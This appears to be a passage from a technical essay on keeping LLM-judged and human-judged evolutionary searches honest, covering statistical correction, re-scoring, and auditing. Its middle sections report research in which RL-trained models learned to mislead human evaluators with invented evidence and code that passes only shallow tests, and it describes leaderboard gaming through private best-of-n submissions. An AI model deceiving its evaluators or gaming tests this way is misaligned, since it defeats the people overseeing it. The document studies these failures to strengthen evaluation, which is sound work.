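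The correction doesn't always help. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to make a corrected estimate more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. By contrast, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that a correction based on five human-labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

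### Why the labels must come from late candidates

A few hundred labels collected before the search can't be reused throughout it, because an evolutionary search changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The bad candidates that survive are the ones the judge misclassifies as good. Lee and colleagues show that the screening formula remains valid when the share of good candidates changes, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased, but the formula does require sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

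Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.3 during the run while its sensitivity stays at 0.9, and it passes 84% of the last generation. The formula gives 90% good candidates with the old error rates, but the correct figure is 70%.

Fiedler found a much larger error when comparing two ordinary language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of labels increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, so a single set of error rates could not describe both.

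Early and late candidates can differ in the same way as these two models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true difference was 4.8, and the 95% interval still excluded the true value. The judge could barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers among Gemma's biology responses. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases, which seems right because no formula can recover information that the judge's verdicts lack.

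The correction also depends on how people choose which candidates to check. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that this choice doesn't depend on earlier verdicts, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, though newer versions relax this assumption. Readers who find an exploit will look for other candidates that use it. They can still do so if they base the correction only on a separate random sample from each score band.

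### Re-scoring candidates during the run

Engineers dealt with unreliable fitness functions long before language models existed. A search for a better turbine blade may need thousands of slow airflow simulations, so engineers often replace most of them with a fast approximation, such as a neural network. In the early 2000s, Yaochu Jin, Markus Olhofer and Bernhard Sendhoff found that such a search can settle on a false optimum, a design that scores well only under the approximation.

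Their remedy, evolution control, scores some candidates with the true fitness function. Individual-based control does this for part of every generation, while generation-based control does it for the whole population in selected generations. They adjusted how often the search used the true function based on the approximation's current accuracy, and updated the approximation with the new results.

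With a language model judge, people would supply the more accurate scores. Scoring the top ten candidates in each of 25 generations takes 250 readings, or about 21 hours at five minutes each. Scoring a full population of 100 every fifth generation takes 500 readings. Two readers may also score the same candidate differently, whereas a turbine simulation gives the same answer every time.

Mixing human and judge scores can distort the ranking. Suppose the judge overrates every candidate by two points and people re-score only the top ten. Those ten lose two points each and may fall below worse candidates that nobody has read. To avoid this, the program should subtract the judge's average error from the unread candidates' scores, or choose parents only from candidates that people have read. The top ten are probably more overrated than the rest, which would make the first option less reliable.

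People can also veto candidates instead of scoring them. This takes less time and avoids mixed scales, but any exploit they miss stays in the population.

### Readers who approve wrong answers

Human readers make repeatable errors too. They tend to prefer longer answers and more jargon, though less strongly than reward models do. They may also lack the time or knowledge to check a claim.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how optimization affects the accuracy of human evaluators. They used reinforcement learning rather than evolution to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval. Reward models trained on human judgments scored the answers, and programs earned a reward by passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study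 had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

People then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program. Approval rose in all three experiments, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
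|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. In the first experiment, the people who read the trained model's arguments had an error rate above 50%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model's incorrect programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often and were harder to read.

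The time limit probably explains part of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But someone with 200 candidates to check in a day may be just as rushed. The generators were also much weaker than current ones, which can presumably write more convincing wrong answers.

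These errors weaken the 3/n rule, which assumes that readers recognize every exploit they see. If they recognize only a share d, the upper bound becomes 3/(d × n). In the first experiment, people approved 65.1% of wrong answers after the model was trained, up from 41.0% before, so d was about 0.35. With that d, the bound for 50 apparently clean candidates would rise from 6% to 17%. One can estimate d by planting candidates with known faults among the real ones and counting how many the readers catch.

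Agreement between readers is a poor substitute for this test. In the programming experiment, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between readers would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. Most of their agreement therefore seems to come from shared mistakes or habits, such as trying the same easy tests.

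Giving readers better tools and more time addresses this more directly than adding readers does. A reader who can open every cited source may catch an invented quotation that ten rushed readers would accept.

### When human votes choose the winner

Once human verdicts influence which candidates survive, the human readers become part of the fitness function, and the search can exploit their preferences as it would a model judge's.

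This can happen on Chatbot Arena without anyone running an evolutionary program. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, which is best-of-n selection with the public as the judge. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

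The optimizer's curse implies that the highest rating among 27 equally good versions would on average be two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting the number of versions, for example to three, which would reduce the average error to 0.85 standard errors. They also recommend that the site publish every result permanently. Some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

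Collecting new votes on the winner would remove the effect of luck but not any bias in the voters' taste. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. That is slightly overstated, because correct answers are often more persuasive than wrong ones. But voters can't check everything they read, so a version that sounds better will win some votes it doesn't deserve.

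Companies can also train on data from the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of this data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the gain may be real improvement at handling the kinds of requests visitors make. Singh and colleagues regard the gain as overfitting to the site, and a test built from similar requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

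A search guided by people therefore needs separate auditors whose verdicts never reach the program or the generator. The auditors should also work differently from the readers who guided the search. Sixty five-minute readings take five hours. In that time, an auditor could spend an hour on each of five finalists, checking the sources and running the code.
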